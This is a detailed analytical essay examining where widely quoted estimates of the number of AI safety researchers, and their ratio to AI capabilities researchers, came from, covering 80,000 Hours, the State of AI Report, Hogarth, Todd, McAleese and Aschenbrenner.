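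The 2025 profile compares McAleese's figure of 1,100 for 2025 with the old estimate of 300 for 2022, not the 400 that replaced it. Starting from 300, the field would have grown 3.7 times, compared with 2.75 times starting from 400. The profile also describes the 300 as people working on "catastrophic" risks, a looser word than the original's "existential". McAleese published his new total in late September 2025, so 80,000 Hours must have added this comparison after the profile first appeared.

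Its current estimate of a few thousand covers an even wider group, and 80,000 Hours acknowledges that not all of them focus on power-seeking AI. Its February 2026 article, *How AI could create the world's biggest problems*, refers to risks from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can compete with people at almost all mental work, or at least the most economically valuable kinds. Those risks include AI systems that people can't control, new bioweapons, war between great powers and the mistreatment of digital beings whose welfare might matter. A biosecurity specialist who studies how AI could help terrorists make a virus would fit this description, but might not have appeared in any of the sources that Hilton used in 2022.

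80,000 Hours doesn't give a method or an interval for "a few thousand". It went above 1,100 because it thinks McAleese included only organisations that explicitly call themselves AI safety organisations. This isn't quite accurate, since McAleese's stated aim in *AI safety field growth analysis 2025* was to include organisations that focused on AGI safety or contributed significantly to it, and his list includes the European AI Office and CSET. But McAleese's readers had found similar gaps, so 80,000 Hours is probably right that the count is too low.

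The 2022 profile compared spending on AI safety with spending on capabilities, but 80,000 Hours now compares the few thousand people with the staff of organizations working on other causes, such as the 3,000 to 4,000 employees of the Nature Conservancy and the more than 8,000 at the World Health Organization. Those figures count all employees, including accountants and fundraisers, so a matching figure for AI would need to include the support staff whom Hilton left out.

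When 80,000 Hours posted its revised estimate in January 2023, one reader asked how many people should be working on the problem. Another suggested a minimum of a few thousand full-time workers, based on what it had taken to solve similar problems. Under the new, broader definition, the field may have reached that size, though 80,000 Hours still considers it severely neglected.

*How we rank the world's most pressing problems (and why)*, a chapter of 80,000 Hours' career guide, gives a lower estimate of "probably around 1,000" people researching AI alignment and control. The footnote cites McAleese's 1,100, but only the 600 technical workers in that total could be researching alignment and control. The guide also puts the number of people working on many other AI risks in the tens. That is hard to reconcile with a total of a few thousand, unless many people work on the remaining risks or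 McAleese missed most of the field.

In the same chapter, 80,000 Hours estimates that fewer than 10,000 capabilities researchers work on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced systems, but it doesn't compare this figure with its safety count. Dividing this estimate by 1,000 gives a ratio of less than 10 to 1, and dividing it by 600 gives less than 17 to 1.

80,000 Hours has commissioned newer estimates from a superforecaster, a person with an exceptional record of accurate predictions, but they aren't public. Todd mentioned them when a reader of his Substack newsletter, who remembered 80,000 Hours giving a figure of 200 in about 2021, asked whether anyone had counted the people working on each type of AI risk. He added that, from his own knowledge of the organisations, he was "pretty confident" that thousands of people, but not tens of thousands, were working on misalignment alone. That is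 at least twice the career guide's figure for much the same group. The 400 from December 2022 is still the latest 80,000 Hours estimate with a published method of its own.

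## The State of AI Report and Ian Hogarth's Financial Times essay

The 80,000 Hours estimate of 300 people in August 2022 covered the whole world. Two months later, the *State of AI Report*, an annual review of AI research and business, gave the same number for safety researchers at large AI labs alone. Assuming similar definitions, both numbers can be right only if almost nobody worked on safety outside those labs, but McAleese had just listed more than 200 technical researchers who did.

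Nathan Benaich, who runs the venture capital firm Air Street Capital, and Ian Hogarth, an investor who had co-founded the concert service Songkick, wrote the State of AI Report from 2018 to 2022. The report is a long slide deck, free to download, and it reaches people who don't read the Effective Altruism Forum. Kahn (2022), in *Big tech has not monopolized big A.I. models*, a newsletter for *Fortune*, called it a "must-read snapshot".

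### Two counts in 2021

The *State of AI Report* (Hogarth and Benaich, 2021) gives two figures for the number of safety researchers. It states in the executive summary that fewer than 50 researchers were working full-time on AI safety at "the major AI labs", and on a slide 150 pages later that fewer than 100 worked on alignment at seven leading AI organisations.

The figure of 100 comes with more explanation. A note on the slide attributes the numbers to "primary research by State of AI team", but doesn't specify whether the team asked the organisations or checked their staff pages. According to the note, the numbers cover long-term alignment research and exclude safety work on nearer-term problems. A chart shows industry labs in blue and academic ones in red.

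The text of the slides names only three of the seven organisations: DeepMind (which had the largest team), Anthropic and "HCAI". HCAI is probably Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI). According to the slides, a third of HCAI's staff worked on long-term alignment, which is unlikely to have been true of Stanford's similarly named institute. Hogarth later gave a figure for OpenAI from the same research. The other three names appear only in the chart.

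The two figures are compatible, since any number below 50 is also below 100. They probably differ because the seven organisations include academic groups, which few people would call major AI labs. There could, for example, have been 45 alignment researchers at the companies and another 45 at universities.

The labels are still odd. The State of AI Report notes that alignment is only a part of safety, so a count of safety researchers should be higher than a count of alignment researchers at the same labs. The summary seems to use "AI safety" to mean only alignment.

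Neither figure was a worldwide total. The next slides mention several smaller groups that had recently started work on alignment, including the Alignment Research Center, the research organisation Ought and Redwood Research, which had ten people. These groups were probably not among the seven. The web page that now presents Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2021* carries a warning that the count covered selected organisations and "could not describe the whole safety field".

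Dividing Todd's worldwide figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers by 50 gives a ratio of 2,000 to 1, but the 50 includes only researchers at a handful of organisations.

### The 300 "at large AI labs"

*State of AI Report 2022* (Benaich and Hogarth, 2022) was the first edition with a separate section on safety. Nitarshan Rajkumar, a doctoral student at Cambridge, helped Benaich and Hogarth with it. One slide gives an estimate of 300 researchers "now working full-time on AI safety", with no mention of where they worked. On the report's launch page, Benaich and Hogarth twice wrote that the 300 were "at large AI labs" and compared them with the "under 100" of the year before.

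The slide seems to describe the whole field. Its examples of growth include two new non-profits, the Center for AI Safety and the Fund for Alignment Research, and an online AI safety course that had attracted more than 750 people. It then compares the 300 with the number of AI researchers in general. These examples and the comparison would make little sense if the 300 all worked for a few companies.

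McAleese's table, published within weeks of the report, also makes 300 safety researchers at the labs hard to believe. He estimated that OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic had 55 technical safety researchers together, and his upper bounds for the three total only 150. To reach 300, the other large labs would have needed at least 150 more between them. His table leaves out Google Brain and Meta, which could have had some, but probably not that many.

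Two worldwide estimates of 300 were already available by then, McAleese's for technical researchers and Hilton's August estimate for 80,000 Hours. Either would fit the slide's wording, but the slide's text doesn't credit the 300 to anyone, so linking it to either estimate is an inference.

The launch page could be right if "safety researchers" included everyone who trained chatbots to refuse harmful requests or tested them for bias. The large labs might have had 300 such people in 2022. But Mentat's digest for March 2026 lists 373 safety staff, so the number would have grown by only a quarter in more than three years, while the same companies hired thousands of people.

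Most likely, someone summarising the slide turned a worldwide total into a count of lab staff. The 2021 figure covered a list of organisations, and a writer who wanted to show growth since then could easily have described the new figure the same way. The slide itself includes no comparison with the previous year.

The change of scope also makes the growth on the launch page look much faster than it probably was. An increase from under 100 to 300 would mean the labs at least tripled their safety staff in a year. McAleese's 2022 estimates for the four organisations known by name from the 2021 count add up to 80. Unless the other three had grown a great deal, repeating the 2021 count in 2022 might have found a total not far from 100 again.

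The mistake would change a worldwide ratio in the other direction. Someone who believed that the large labs had 300 safety researchers would need to add those who worked elsewhere. McAleese's table lists 222 technical researchers outside OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic, which would bring the total to 522. With 100,000 capabilities researchers, the ratio would then be about 190 to 1, compared with about 360 to 1 using McAleese's own total of 277.

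The word "full-time" on the slide, read strictly, also excludes people who do safety research part-time. One was Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, who had begun to spend half his time on safety research, according to the same slide.

The current page for Benaich and Hogarth's *State of AI Report 2022* no longer includes the claim and refers only to a small field that is attracting more people. But Benaich's *State of AI Report* reference file for language models, last updated in July 2026, still lists about 300 researchers "at large AI labs" among the findings for 2022. A chatbot that relies on this file could easily repeat the number.

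### The "30x" label and the funding comparison

The slide with the figure of 300 also has a chart headed "Researchers by venue/field" and a label that reads "30x". The label may refer to the gap between AI safety and the rest of AI, in which case the rest would have about 9,000 researchers, less than a tenth of Todd's 100,000. It could also refer to growth, because the text beside it describes the broader field as "growing faster than ever".

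Growth may be the better guess for what the slide's number means, because the slide's text puts the gap at "orders of magnitude", and the plural normally means at least a hundredfold. Harris gave a ratio of 30 to 1 five months later, but the matching number alone is weak evidence that he took it from this slide.

The next slide compares funding. In 2022, the State of AI team found that venture capital and philanthropic funding for safety combined was less than what DeepMind spent on operations in 2018. They counted all of Anthropic's fundraising as money for safety, and fundraising by companies such as Cohere and Hugging Face as money for capabilities.

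That treatment of Anthropic is generous. According to the 2021 edition, 42% of Anthropic's staff worked on alignment. If the company divided its money the same way, less than half went to alignment, and some of the rest paid for work that made its models more capable. The gap in funding would then be wider than the slide shows.

### Hogarth's essay

In April 2023 Hogarth published *We must slow down the race to God-like AI* in the *Financial Times*. "God-like AI" is his term for a superintelligent computer that learns by itself and can change the world around it. He describes a dinner in London two months earlier, where an AI researcher told him that artificial general intelligence was "possible from now onwards". He argues that a few companies are racing to build it without knowing how to make it safe, and that governments should step in.

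Hogarth calls the number of people working on alignment "vanishingly small", citing the 2021 State of AI Report. He writes that the report found fewer than 100 alignment researchers across "the core AGI labs", with 2% of staff at DeepMind and about 7% at OpenAI working on alignment. These figures were 18 months old when he published the essay.

The essay also described the group differently. The original slide counted researchers at seven leading organisations, some of them academic, and a university group like CHAI is hardly a core AGI lab. For the companies alone, Hogarth could have used the lower figure in his own executive summary, fewer than 50. His wording probably overstates the number of alignment researchers at the companies, which weakens his case slightly.

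He didn't use the 300 from the newer edition either, although that was also his report. If he had thought of it as a count of lab staff, it would have been the obvious number to update. But he may have preferred a smaller number, or one from his own team's research, so this is only mild evidence that the launch page was wrong.

The essay also gives a different impression of the labs than the slides do. In 2021 Hogarth and Benaich picked out the two organisations with the highest shares, Anthropic and HCAI. Hogarth's essay gives the shares for DeepMind and OpenAI and leaves out the other two.

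| Organisation | Share of total headcount working on alignment, 2021 | Other staff for each alignment researcher |
|---|---|---|
| DeepMind | 2% | 49 |
| OpenAI | About 7% | About 13 |
| "HCAI" (probably CHAI) | 36% | 1.8 |
| Anthropic | 42% | 1.4 |

Hogarth discloses in both the essay and the 2022 report that he is an investor in Anthropic. He doesn't mention Anthropic's 42%, although citing it could have promoted the company. He wanted to describe the competition between DeepMind and OpenAI, and those two companies also made his point better.

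None of the ratios in the table is close to hundreds to one, and all of them probably overstate the ratio of capabilities researchers to alignment researchers, because the "other staff" include lawyers, recruiters and office managers, as well as anyone working on nearer-term safety. Counting only researchers can make a large difference. The 2022 overview of technical alignment work puts 23% of OpenAI's researchers on alignment, more than three times the share Hogarth gives, though some of the difference could also be due to hiring between the two dates.

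Hogarth concludes from these shares that most resources at the labs were going towards making AI more capable, not safer. That is very likely true, but his figures show only that most of the staff weren't doing long-term alignment research. For example, a DeepMind biologist using AI to predict the shapes of proteins would have been in the other 98%, though her work may not have brought God-like AI any closer.

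The shares also allow a rough check on the claim that the major labs had fewer than 50 researchers. One of McAleese's readers put OpenAI's staff at about 300 in 2021, and 7% of that is 21 people. (Aschenbrenner mentions an OpenAI alignment team of about seven, which must be a narrower group.) DeepMind had the largest team, so it would have had at least 21 as well. That leaves at most seven people at Anthropic and any other company combined. Even if all seven worked at Anthropic, where the share was 42%, it would have had only about 17 employees. This is just about possible for a company in its first year, but the estimate of 300 is rough, and a lower number would leave room for more researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere.

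As an example of alignment work, Hogarth describes how alignment researchers at OpenAI helped train GPT-4 to refuse harmful questions, such as how to self-harm. Some people who count safety researchers would class this borderline work as capabilities research. It may also fall outside Hogarth's own count, since the 2021 slide excluded safety work on nearer-term issues. He regards most of the progress so far as cosmetic, because determined testers have always managed to get past the refusals.

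Hogarth doesn't turn any of these figures into a ratio, so his essay can't be the origin of "hundreds to one". It appeared within weeks of Harris's talk and Aschenbrenner's essay, and it gave Financial Times readers the same general picture, that very few people were working on safety.

### Reception and the British government

Longreads recommended the essay in *We Must Slow Down the Race to God-Like AI* (2023), praising Hogarth's expertise and his "frank and unexpectedly personal perspective". The person who shared it on the Effective Altruism Forum, under the title *We must slow down the race to God-like AI*, thought Hogarth had got a lot of things right and found the ending moving. In the ending, Hogarth writes about his sister, a doctor who died of a brain tumour in 2015, and says he understands why people want to believe in what a superhuman AI could do.

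A newspaper column that Today in the Markets republished discussed two of Hogarth's proposals. He wanted legislators to question the heads of AI labs under oath about safety risks, and wanted an international AGI research agency modelled on the particle physics laboratory CERN. The columnist thought such an agency would remove the dangers of a race between private companies.

In June 2023, two months after the essay, the British government appointed Hogarth to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce. The taskforce became the AI Safety Institute that November and has been called the AI Security Institute since 2025. McAleese counted 50 full-time equivalents in technical safety research there that year, at least half as many as Hogarth and Benaich had found across all seven organisations in 2021.

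## Where the figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers came from

The two highest ratios people cite, 1,000 to 1 and about 300 to 1, are based on different safety counts but the same capabilities count of 100,000. McAleese and Hilton built their safety counts from lists of organisations that readers could check. Nobody seems to have counted the 100,000 capabilities researchers this way. The figure goes back at least to Todd's 2022 Twitter thread.

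### Todd's thread

Todd was answering people who thought AI safety was saturated, meaning it already had about as many people as it could use. According to McAleese's summary of the thread in his 2022 post, Todd replied that there were only about ten safety groups with about ten researchers each, up from about 30 researchers in 2017, and that more than 100,000 researchers worked on capabilities. The summary gives no source for any of these numbers.

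Todd estimated the number of safety researchers by multiplying two guesses, the number of groups and the size of a typical group. McAleese's table lists 21 organisations and university groups, with an average of about nine technical researchers each. Todd was nearly right about the size, but he had only half as many groups and left out the 80 or so people who didn't belong to any group.

He had little reason to be careful with the figure of 100,000, because 20,000 capabilities researchers would have led to the same conclusion about whether a field of 100 people was saturated.

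In October 2022 Todd commented under McAleese's post that the thread had been "off the top of head" and was missing the last year of growth. The remark about growth must refer mainly to safety researchers, since that was the number they were discussing. "Off the top of head" seems to apply to the whole thread, including the figure of 100,000.

### Todd's revision to 40,000

In the same comment, Todd pointed McAleese to a newer estimate in a footnote to a 2022 introduction to effective altruism, of which Todd was a main author. The footnote raised the safety count from 100 to 300 and cut the capabilities count to 40,000, less than half the number in the thread.

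Todd started from two figures for 2020. That year, 87,000 people published AI research on arXiv, a website where researchers post papers. The *Global AI Talent Report*, by the Canadian company Element AI, found 155,000 people worldwide whose social media labels placed them in AI research or engineering. Todd roughly halved the smaller figure.

The thread's "100,000+" falls between these two figures, so Todd may have had one of them in mind. This is only a guess, because neither the comment nor the footnote links either figure to the thread.

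Todd applied a discount because some people in AI engineering don't work on new advances. This makes sense for the 155,000, since a bank employee who installs fraud-detection software might call herself an AI engineer. It makes less sense for the 87,000, who had all published research, and he gave no evidence for cutting them by half instead of by a third or by nine tenths. The 87,000 could also be too high because it includes students who helped with one paper and then left the field, or too low because many researchers at companies publish nothing. The 40,000 is still a guess, though it has a better starting point than the thread's figure did.

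Todd wrote that both of his numbers were estimates "to within a factor of three or so", and that they could be off by a factor of ten on some interpretations. A factor of three gives a range of about 13,000 to 120,000 capabilities researchers, which still includes the old figure of 100,000.

He counted safety researchers more strictly than capabilities researchers. He rejected the upper end of Leech's estimate of 270 to 830 full-time equivalents, partly because much of it came from adding up small fractions of many researchers' time. But a person who contributed to a single arXiv paper in 2020 was counted as one full researcher in the 87,000. The halving may partly make up for this.

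Todd pointed out a mismatch in the other direction. The 160 notable safety researchers he cited from AI Watch included many people who hadn't published on safety for over a year, whereas all 87,000 authors had published within the year. One of McAleese's readers asked where the 160 came from. Another had looked at AI Watch a few weeks earlier and thought it "very bad". It lacked several mentors from the MATS training programme and, as far as the reader could tell, whole organisations such as Conjecture and the Alignment Research Center.

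With both revisions, the ratio falls from 1,000 to 1 to about 133 to 1. The main text of the introduction gave vaguer figures of "a couple of hundred" researchers working on alignment and "tens of thousands" making AI more powerful. Five months after Todd's comment, Aschenbrenner used counts of 300 safety researchers and 100,000 capabilities researchers. His safety count was the same as Todd's revised one, but his capabilities count was the same as Todd's original one.

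### McAleese's objection

McAleese didn't accept the 100,000 either. In a footnote to his summary of the thread, he wrote that his own estimate was "far lower" because he only counted people who pushed the state of the art forward as capabilities researchers. He gave no number, but added that there were almost certainly fewer safety researchers than capabilities researchers, which implies only a ratio above 1 to 1.

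His narrower definition suits an argument about very advanced AI, but it is hard to apply because every task has its own state of the art. The student who trains a model to spot crop disease may build the best one in the world. Counting only work on general-purpose systems would exclude her, along with many people in robotics and medical imaging, but would include a university researcher who finds a cheaper way to train large language models, even one who has never worked for an AI company. It can also take years to find out whose work mattered, so any count based on this definition would be partly a forecast.

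### The 30,000 people at ICML 2021

Aschenbrenner supported the 100,000 figure with the attendance at one conference, the 2021 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), which he put at 30,000. His likely source is the AI Index, a yearly collection of AI statistics from Stanford University that covers attendance at the major conferences. He may well have reported the number correctly, but ICML took place online that year, so the figure counts online attendees.

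Our World in Data's *Annual attendance at major artificial intelligence conferences* (2025), which republishes the AI Index figures for 13 conferences, attributes a "significant spike" in ICML's attendance in 2021 to the online format. The figures combine in-person and online attendance, so someone who registered and watched one talk from home might count as much as someone who presented a paper. In its 2026 edition, Our World in Data adds that the numbers were either reported by organisers or already published online, so different conferences could be defining an attendee differently.

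Attendance was much lower in the years on either side of the spike. The number of machine-learning researchers surely didn't collapse in 2022, so the attendance figure of 30,000 can't reflect the size of the field.

The online format probably isn't the whole explanation, though. A return to physical meetings could account for the drop after 2021, but ICML was already online in 2020. According to *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), AAAI was the only major AI conference that met in person in 2020, in February, before the pandemic closed most venues. Between ICML's first online year and its second, the organisers may have changed how they counted online visitors, or more people may have got used to attending online.

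Online attendance was already hard to interpret in 2020, when total attendance at nine conferences almost doubled. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* warns that exact numbers were hard to measure, and gives the example of IROS, a robotics conference with an unusually high count. IROS had let people watch its events for up to three months.

The 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) in Singapore gives a better idea of normal attendance. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* (2025) lists 11,039 participants for it. ICLR is one of the three leading machine-learning conferences, along with ICML and NeurIPS. ICML's figure for 2021 was 2.7 times as high, even though the field was smaller then.

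Even an accurate attendance figure would be weak evidence for a worldwide total. Conference attendees include recruiters, students who never go on to do research, and safety researchers, and most machine-learning researchers miss any given conference. Getting from 30,000 attendees to 100,000 researchers means assuming that about three in ten researchers attended ICML in 2021. If attendance was a more typical 11,000, that share would be about one in nine. Both fractions are believable, so ICML's attendance can't confirm or rule out the figure of 100,000.

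### Other counts of AI researchers

Several other people and organisations have published numbers that could be used to estimate how many capabilities researchers there are. These numbers differ more than a hundredfold, mostly because they cover different groups.

| Year | Who is in the count | Number |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | People who published AI research on arXiv that year | 87,000 |
| 2020 | People whose social media labels place them in AI research or engineering | 155,000 |
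| 2020 | Academic computer scientists working on AI (Leech) | 84,000–103,000 |
| 2022 | Researchers working to make AI more powerful (Todd's revision) | 40,000 |
| 2025 | Reviewers for NeurIPS | 20,518 |
| 2025 | Reviewers for ICLR | 18,325 |
| 2026 | All employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI | More than 11,000 |
| 2026 | Capabilities researchers working on frontier AI (80,000 Hours) | Fewer than 10,000 |
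| Current | People working to make AI more powerful (introduction to effective altruism) | "Hundreds of thousands to potentially millions" |

The number of arXiv authors falls within Leech's range for academics, but this match is weaker evidence than it looks. The authors include company researchers, whom Leech left out, and his academics include people who published nothing on arXiv that year. The two groups overlap a great deal, but their totals could be similar by chance.

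All the counts from 2020 also depend on what qualifies as AI. *The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* uses a scheme from the website CSRankings, which divides AI into five areas: artificial intelligence in general, computer vision, machine learning, language processing, and web search and information retrieval. Three of the 13 leading conferences in these areas are for machine learning. Under this scheme, someone who published research on improving a library catalogue's search function would be an AI researcher and count towards the 100,000.

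#### Reviewers

The most exact recent numbers are for reviewers, the researchers who judge papers for a conference. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) brings together the records of the two conferences:

| | ICLR 2024 | ICLR 2025 | NeurIPS 2024 | NeurIPS 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers submitted | 7,262 | 11,603 | 15,671 | 21,575 |
| Reviewers listed | 8,950 | 18,325 | 13,640 | 20,518 |

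Reviewers are a better match for "researchers" than attendees are, because conferences mostly choose reviewers who can assess research. Many people review for both NeurIPS and ICLR. Together, the two lists contain between 20,518 different people, if every 2025 ICLR reviewer also reviewed for NeurIPS, and 38,843, if nobody reviewed for both.

The number of reviewers is therefore a rough lower limit on the number of active machine-learning researchers. The lists leave out researchers who didn't review, including many at companies, and those who reviewed only for conferences on vision or language. They also include some safety researchers. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* points out that the length of such a list doesn't measure how many hours people worked or how much they knew.

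The reviewer lists are also a poor guide to growth. ICLR's list roughly doubled in one year, but the number of researchers is very unlikely to have doubled. Submissions rose by 60%, so the organisers needed more reviewers and probably recruited people they would previously have passed over.

The number of authors could, in principle, be estimated from submissions, but someone who forgot that prolific authors appear more than once could easily get 100,000 from a single conference. If the 21,575 papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2025 had five authors each, they would list about 108,000 names, which would seem to support Todd's thread. If the average author appeared on two papers, those names would belong to only about 54,000 people. The five and the two are made up for illustration.

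#### Company staff

The staff of the leading AI companies is a more useful starting point for estimating McAleese's narrower group. Intelligibberish's *Every AI Safety Researcher Could Fit on One Flight* (2026), a blog post about Olson's column, puts OpenAI's staff at about 4,500. Mentat's total for the four companies is 11,000, which leaves around 6,500 for the other three. Both sources are second-hand, so the numbers are approximate.

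The 11,000 figure is a generous upper limit on the number of capabilities researchers at the four companies, but the worldwide number could be higher. The 80,000 Hours estimate of fewer than 10,000 covers more employers but only includes capabilities researchers working on frontier AI, so the two figures are compatible.

The number of employees could soon become a worse guide to the number of researchers. According to Intelligibberish, OpenAI planned to grow to 8,000 people by the end of 2026, hiring for product development, engineering, research and sales. That would add 3,500 people to the four-company total, but far fewer researchers.

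#### "Potentially millions"

The highest figure comes from *Effective altruism in depth*, the current version of the introduction to effective altruism that Todd revised in 2022. Its sentence about people "working to make AI systems more powerful" is almost the same, but it changes "tens of thousands" to "hundreds of thousands to potentially millions". It also changes the number working on alignment from "a couple of hundred" to "a few thousand".

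Growth could explain the low end of the new capabilities range. Going from 40,000 to 200,000 in four years would take growth of about 50% a year, which is fast but perhaps not impossible given how much money has gone into AI. Reaching a million would take about 124% a year. A figure in the millions makes more sense if it includes people who build products with AI, some of whom Todd tried to exclude in 2022.

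The numbers of capabilities researchers and safety researchers both rose roughly tenfold, so the ratio between them is still around 100 to 1.

### Who the 100,000 could be

When Todd wrote his thread, 100,000 was a reasonable round estimate of how many people published AI research each year. On arXiv, 87,000 people did so in 2020, and growth of just over 7% a year would have brought that number to 100,000 by 2022. The estimate also fits the number of academic computer scientists who worked on AI. Both groups include the crop-disease student and the safety researchers, but the latter number only a few hundred, well under 1% of either group.

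The figure of 100,000 is probably too low for the same groups today. If the number of arXiv authors has grown by 15% a year since 2020, it passed 170,000 in 2025. The growth rate could be higher, since NeurIPS submissions rose 38% in a single year, though some of that rise may come from each researcher writing more papers.

The figure of 100,000 was too low from the start as a count of everyone who works with AI. Element AI had already found 155,000 people in research and engineering in 2020, and it counted only those with the relevant label on social media.

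The figure of 100,000 was far too high as a count of the people building the most advanced systems. Aschenbrenner put OpenAI's entire staff at about 400 in March 2023, and even in 2026 the four companies in Olson's column had only about 11,000 employees between them.

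## Leopold Aschenbrenner's "300 to 1"

The 300 to 1 ratio became well known through Aschenbrenner's (2023) essay *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, where it takes up only a few lines. He argued that far fewer people were working on alignment than outsiders might think, that their research wasn't on track, and that the problem was still solvable. He published the essay on his blog, For Our Posterity, on 29 March 2023 and posted a copy on the Effective Altruism Forum the same day under the username leopold.

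According to Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, Aschenbrenner was valedictorian at Columbia University, a researcher at OpenAI, and then the founder of a hedge fund. He probably hadn't joined OpenAI when he wrote this essay in March 2023. He described the company's hiring plans only "from my understanding", and in *IIIc. Superalignment*, a chapter of his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he wrote that he had spent the past year working on alignment there. His numbers for OpenAI are therefore probably an outsider's.

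### The argument

The essay is mostly about *scalable* alignment, which means keeping control of AI systems whose work people can no longer check. Aschenbrenner imagines GPT-7, a future model that helps run a business. The model generates a plan with a long series of actions and a lot of code, and the owner wants to know whether the plan breaks any laws. AI companies align their current models mainly with RLHF, in which people rate the model's answers. This method stops working if nobody can follow the plan well enough to rate it reliably.

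He then went through the main lines of alignment research and found none of them good enough. He thought the mathematical work at the Alignment Research Center and MIRI was too far removed from real AI systems, and that reverse-engineering neural networks would take too long if very advanced AI arrived soon. The AI companies' best plan was to use weaker AI systems to help supervise stronger ones. He thought this might work, but found it embarrassing that nobody had anything better.

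Still, Aschenbrenner was optimistic. He argued that all the effort put into alignment wouldn't have been enough to build GPT-4, so the lack of progress was almost no evidence that the problem was too hard. He put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next 20 years at about 5%, and wanted billion-dollar projects on the scale of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop covid vaccines.

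The ratio supports both halves of this argument, since a field of 300 people has had little chance to try much, and 100,000 people could still be recruited. Aschenbrenner makes the point about recruitment near the end, where he hopes to "harness that research talent" from a machine-learning community that is huge compared with the alignment community. Counting everyone in machine learning makes sense for that purpose, because even the student with the crop-disease model could learn to do alignment research.

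### How he got to 300 to 1

Aschenbrenner took the 300 from "a recent post", which was almost certainly McAleese's count from six months earlier. McAleese's summary gives "about 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers", and the essay uses nearly the same words. Hilton's estimate for 80,000 Hours was more recent and also implied about 300 technical researchers, but its headline figure was 400. It makes little difference which one Aschenbrenner used, because Hilton based his estimate partly on McAleese's table.

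If the source was McAleese's post, both numbers in the ratio may have come from it, because the post also summarises Todd's Twitter thread, which gives a figure of 100,000 capabilities researchers. Aschenbrenner doesn't mention McAleese's objection to that figure. He supports it with attendance at the ICML conference, but the attendance figure for that year is a poor guide to the size of the field.

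Dividing 100,000 by 300 gives a ratio of 333 to 1, which he rounds down to about 300 to 1. He accepts the figure of 300 safety researchers "if we're counting generously", so he suspects the true number is lower, and he puts the number of capabilities researchers at 100,000 or more. Both qualifications would raise the ratio, which makes 300 to 1 a low estimate by his own reckoning.

The names of the two groups change as the essay goes on:

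| Part of the essay | Larger side | Smaller side |
|---|---|---|
| Main text, where he gives the counts | At least 100,000 researchers working on machine learning or AI "in total" | 300 full-time technical AI safety researchers |
| Main text, one sentence later | Capabilities researchers | AGI safety researchers |
| Summary at the top | "Plausibly" 100,000 machine-learning capabilities researchers | 300 alignment researchers |

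For the larger group, Aschenbrenner starts with everyone who does research on AI. That includes the 300 safety researchers, though removing them only lowers the ratio from 333 to 332. More importantly, in the next sentence he calls everyone else a capabilities researcher, without arguing that they all make AI more capable in a way that matters for safety.

The summary also narrows the smaller group. McAleese counted technical safety researchers, and alignment is only part of that field. If some of the 300 worked on other parts, the summary overstates the number of alignment researchers. Counting only alignment researchers would then raise the ratio, while counting only capabilities researchers would lower it.

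The summary also leaves out the post behind the 300, the remark about counting generously, the "at least" qualifying the 100,000, and the year of the conference attendance. Someone who read only the essay's first page would still know from the word "plausibly" that the 100,000 was a guess, but would have no reason to doubt the 300.

### Seven people at OpenAI

Aschenbrenner also compared numbers within OpenAI. He put its scalable alignment team at about seven researchers and the whole company at about 400 people, a ratio of roughly 57 to 1. He called this "a little better" than the worldwide ratio, meaning better for safety. That understates the difference, since 57 to 1 is less than a fifth of 300 to 1.

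He acknowledged that not all of the 400 were researchers. If half of them were, for example, the ratio would be about 29 to 1. He also thought that the seven weren't among OpenAI's most celebrated researchers, which a ratio of people wouldn't show.

The count of seven is also narrow because it covers only one team. The figures from McAleese, Hogarth and the 2022 overview of technical alignment all imply 20 to 30 people at OpenAI. With 30 people, the ratio is about 13 to 1 instead of 57 to 1. Aschenbrenner was probably right about the team itself, since a commenter on the forum later guessed that it had five to ten members before OpenAI set up its larger Superalignment team, which had about 20.

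A footnote gives rougher figures for three other AI labs, which he introduces by admitting that he doesn't have great numbers for DeepMind:

| Lab | People on alignment | Total staff | Staff per person on alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | About 7 | About 400 | About 57 |
| DeepMind | 10–20 | More than 1,000 | At least 50–100 |
| Anthropic | 20–30, including interpretability | Somewhat over 100 | At least 3–5 |
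| Google Brain | Almost none | Not given | – |

The first three rows add up to 37 to 57 people on alignment out of roughly 1,500 employees, or 26 to 41 employees for each person on alignment. This is about a tenth of the worldwide ratio. McAleese's estimates for the same three companies add up to 55 technical safety researchers, which is within Aschenbrenner's range, but McAleese put more of them at OpenAI and fewer at Anthropic than Aschenbrenner did.

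The footnote also suggests that Aschenbrenner thought 300 was a generous count. He considered much of the work outside these labs too theoretical or only vaguely related to the problem. Comparing only the 37 to 57 people at the labs with his 100,000 would give a ratio between about 1,750 and 2,700 to 1. He didn't make this calculation, but it shows how much the ratio depends on which alignment research the person counting considers worthwhile.

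Olson's Bloomberg column from March 2026 makes a newer comparison of the same kind. The share she reports, 3.4%, falls within the 2.5% to 3.8% range that Aschenbrenner's figures give for three companies in 2023, but this doesn't show that the share stayed the same. Mentat notes that the column doesn't define "safety", and that alignment research, policy, and trust and safety are different jobs.

Mentat gives about 200 safety staff at OpenAI in 2026, compared with Aschenbrenner's seven in 2023. By Intelligibberish's figure of about 4,500 employees, the safety share of staff would have risen from under 2% to more than 4%. Some of that increase could be real growth in alignment research, but much of it must come from counting many kinds of safety job instead of one team.

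### How readers answered

The essay did well on the Effective Altruism Forum, reaching a score of 330. A moderator, Lizka, featured it on 10 April. She thought its core message was important and liked that it made specific claims, including its numbers, that people could disagree with.

#### Who belongs on which side

Charlie Guthmann, commenting on the copy posted by leopold, quoted the ratio and asked where the boundary was between safety and capabilities researchers. A friend of his was doing a PhD in machine learning, barely knew about effective altruism, and would never have called himself a safety researcher. But most of the friend's work was about how AI systems behave in situations unlike their training data, which sounded to Guthmann a lot like safety research.

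Another reader answered that the friend might just be testing how well models generalise, which people often do in order to improve them. Both readers could be right, because a model that behaves predictably in unfamiliar situations is safer and also more useful. In Aschenbrenner's calculation, the friend is one of the 100,000 people who do AI research, because McAleese would have had no way of finding him.

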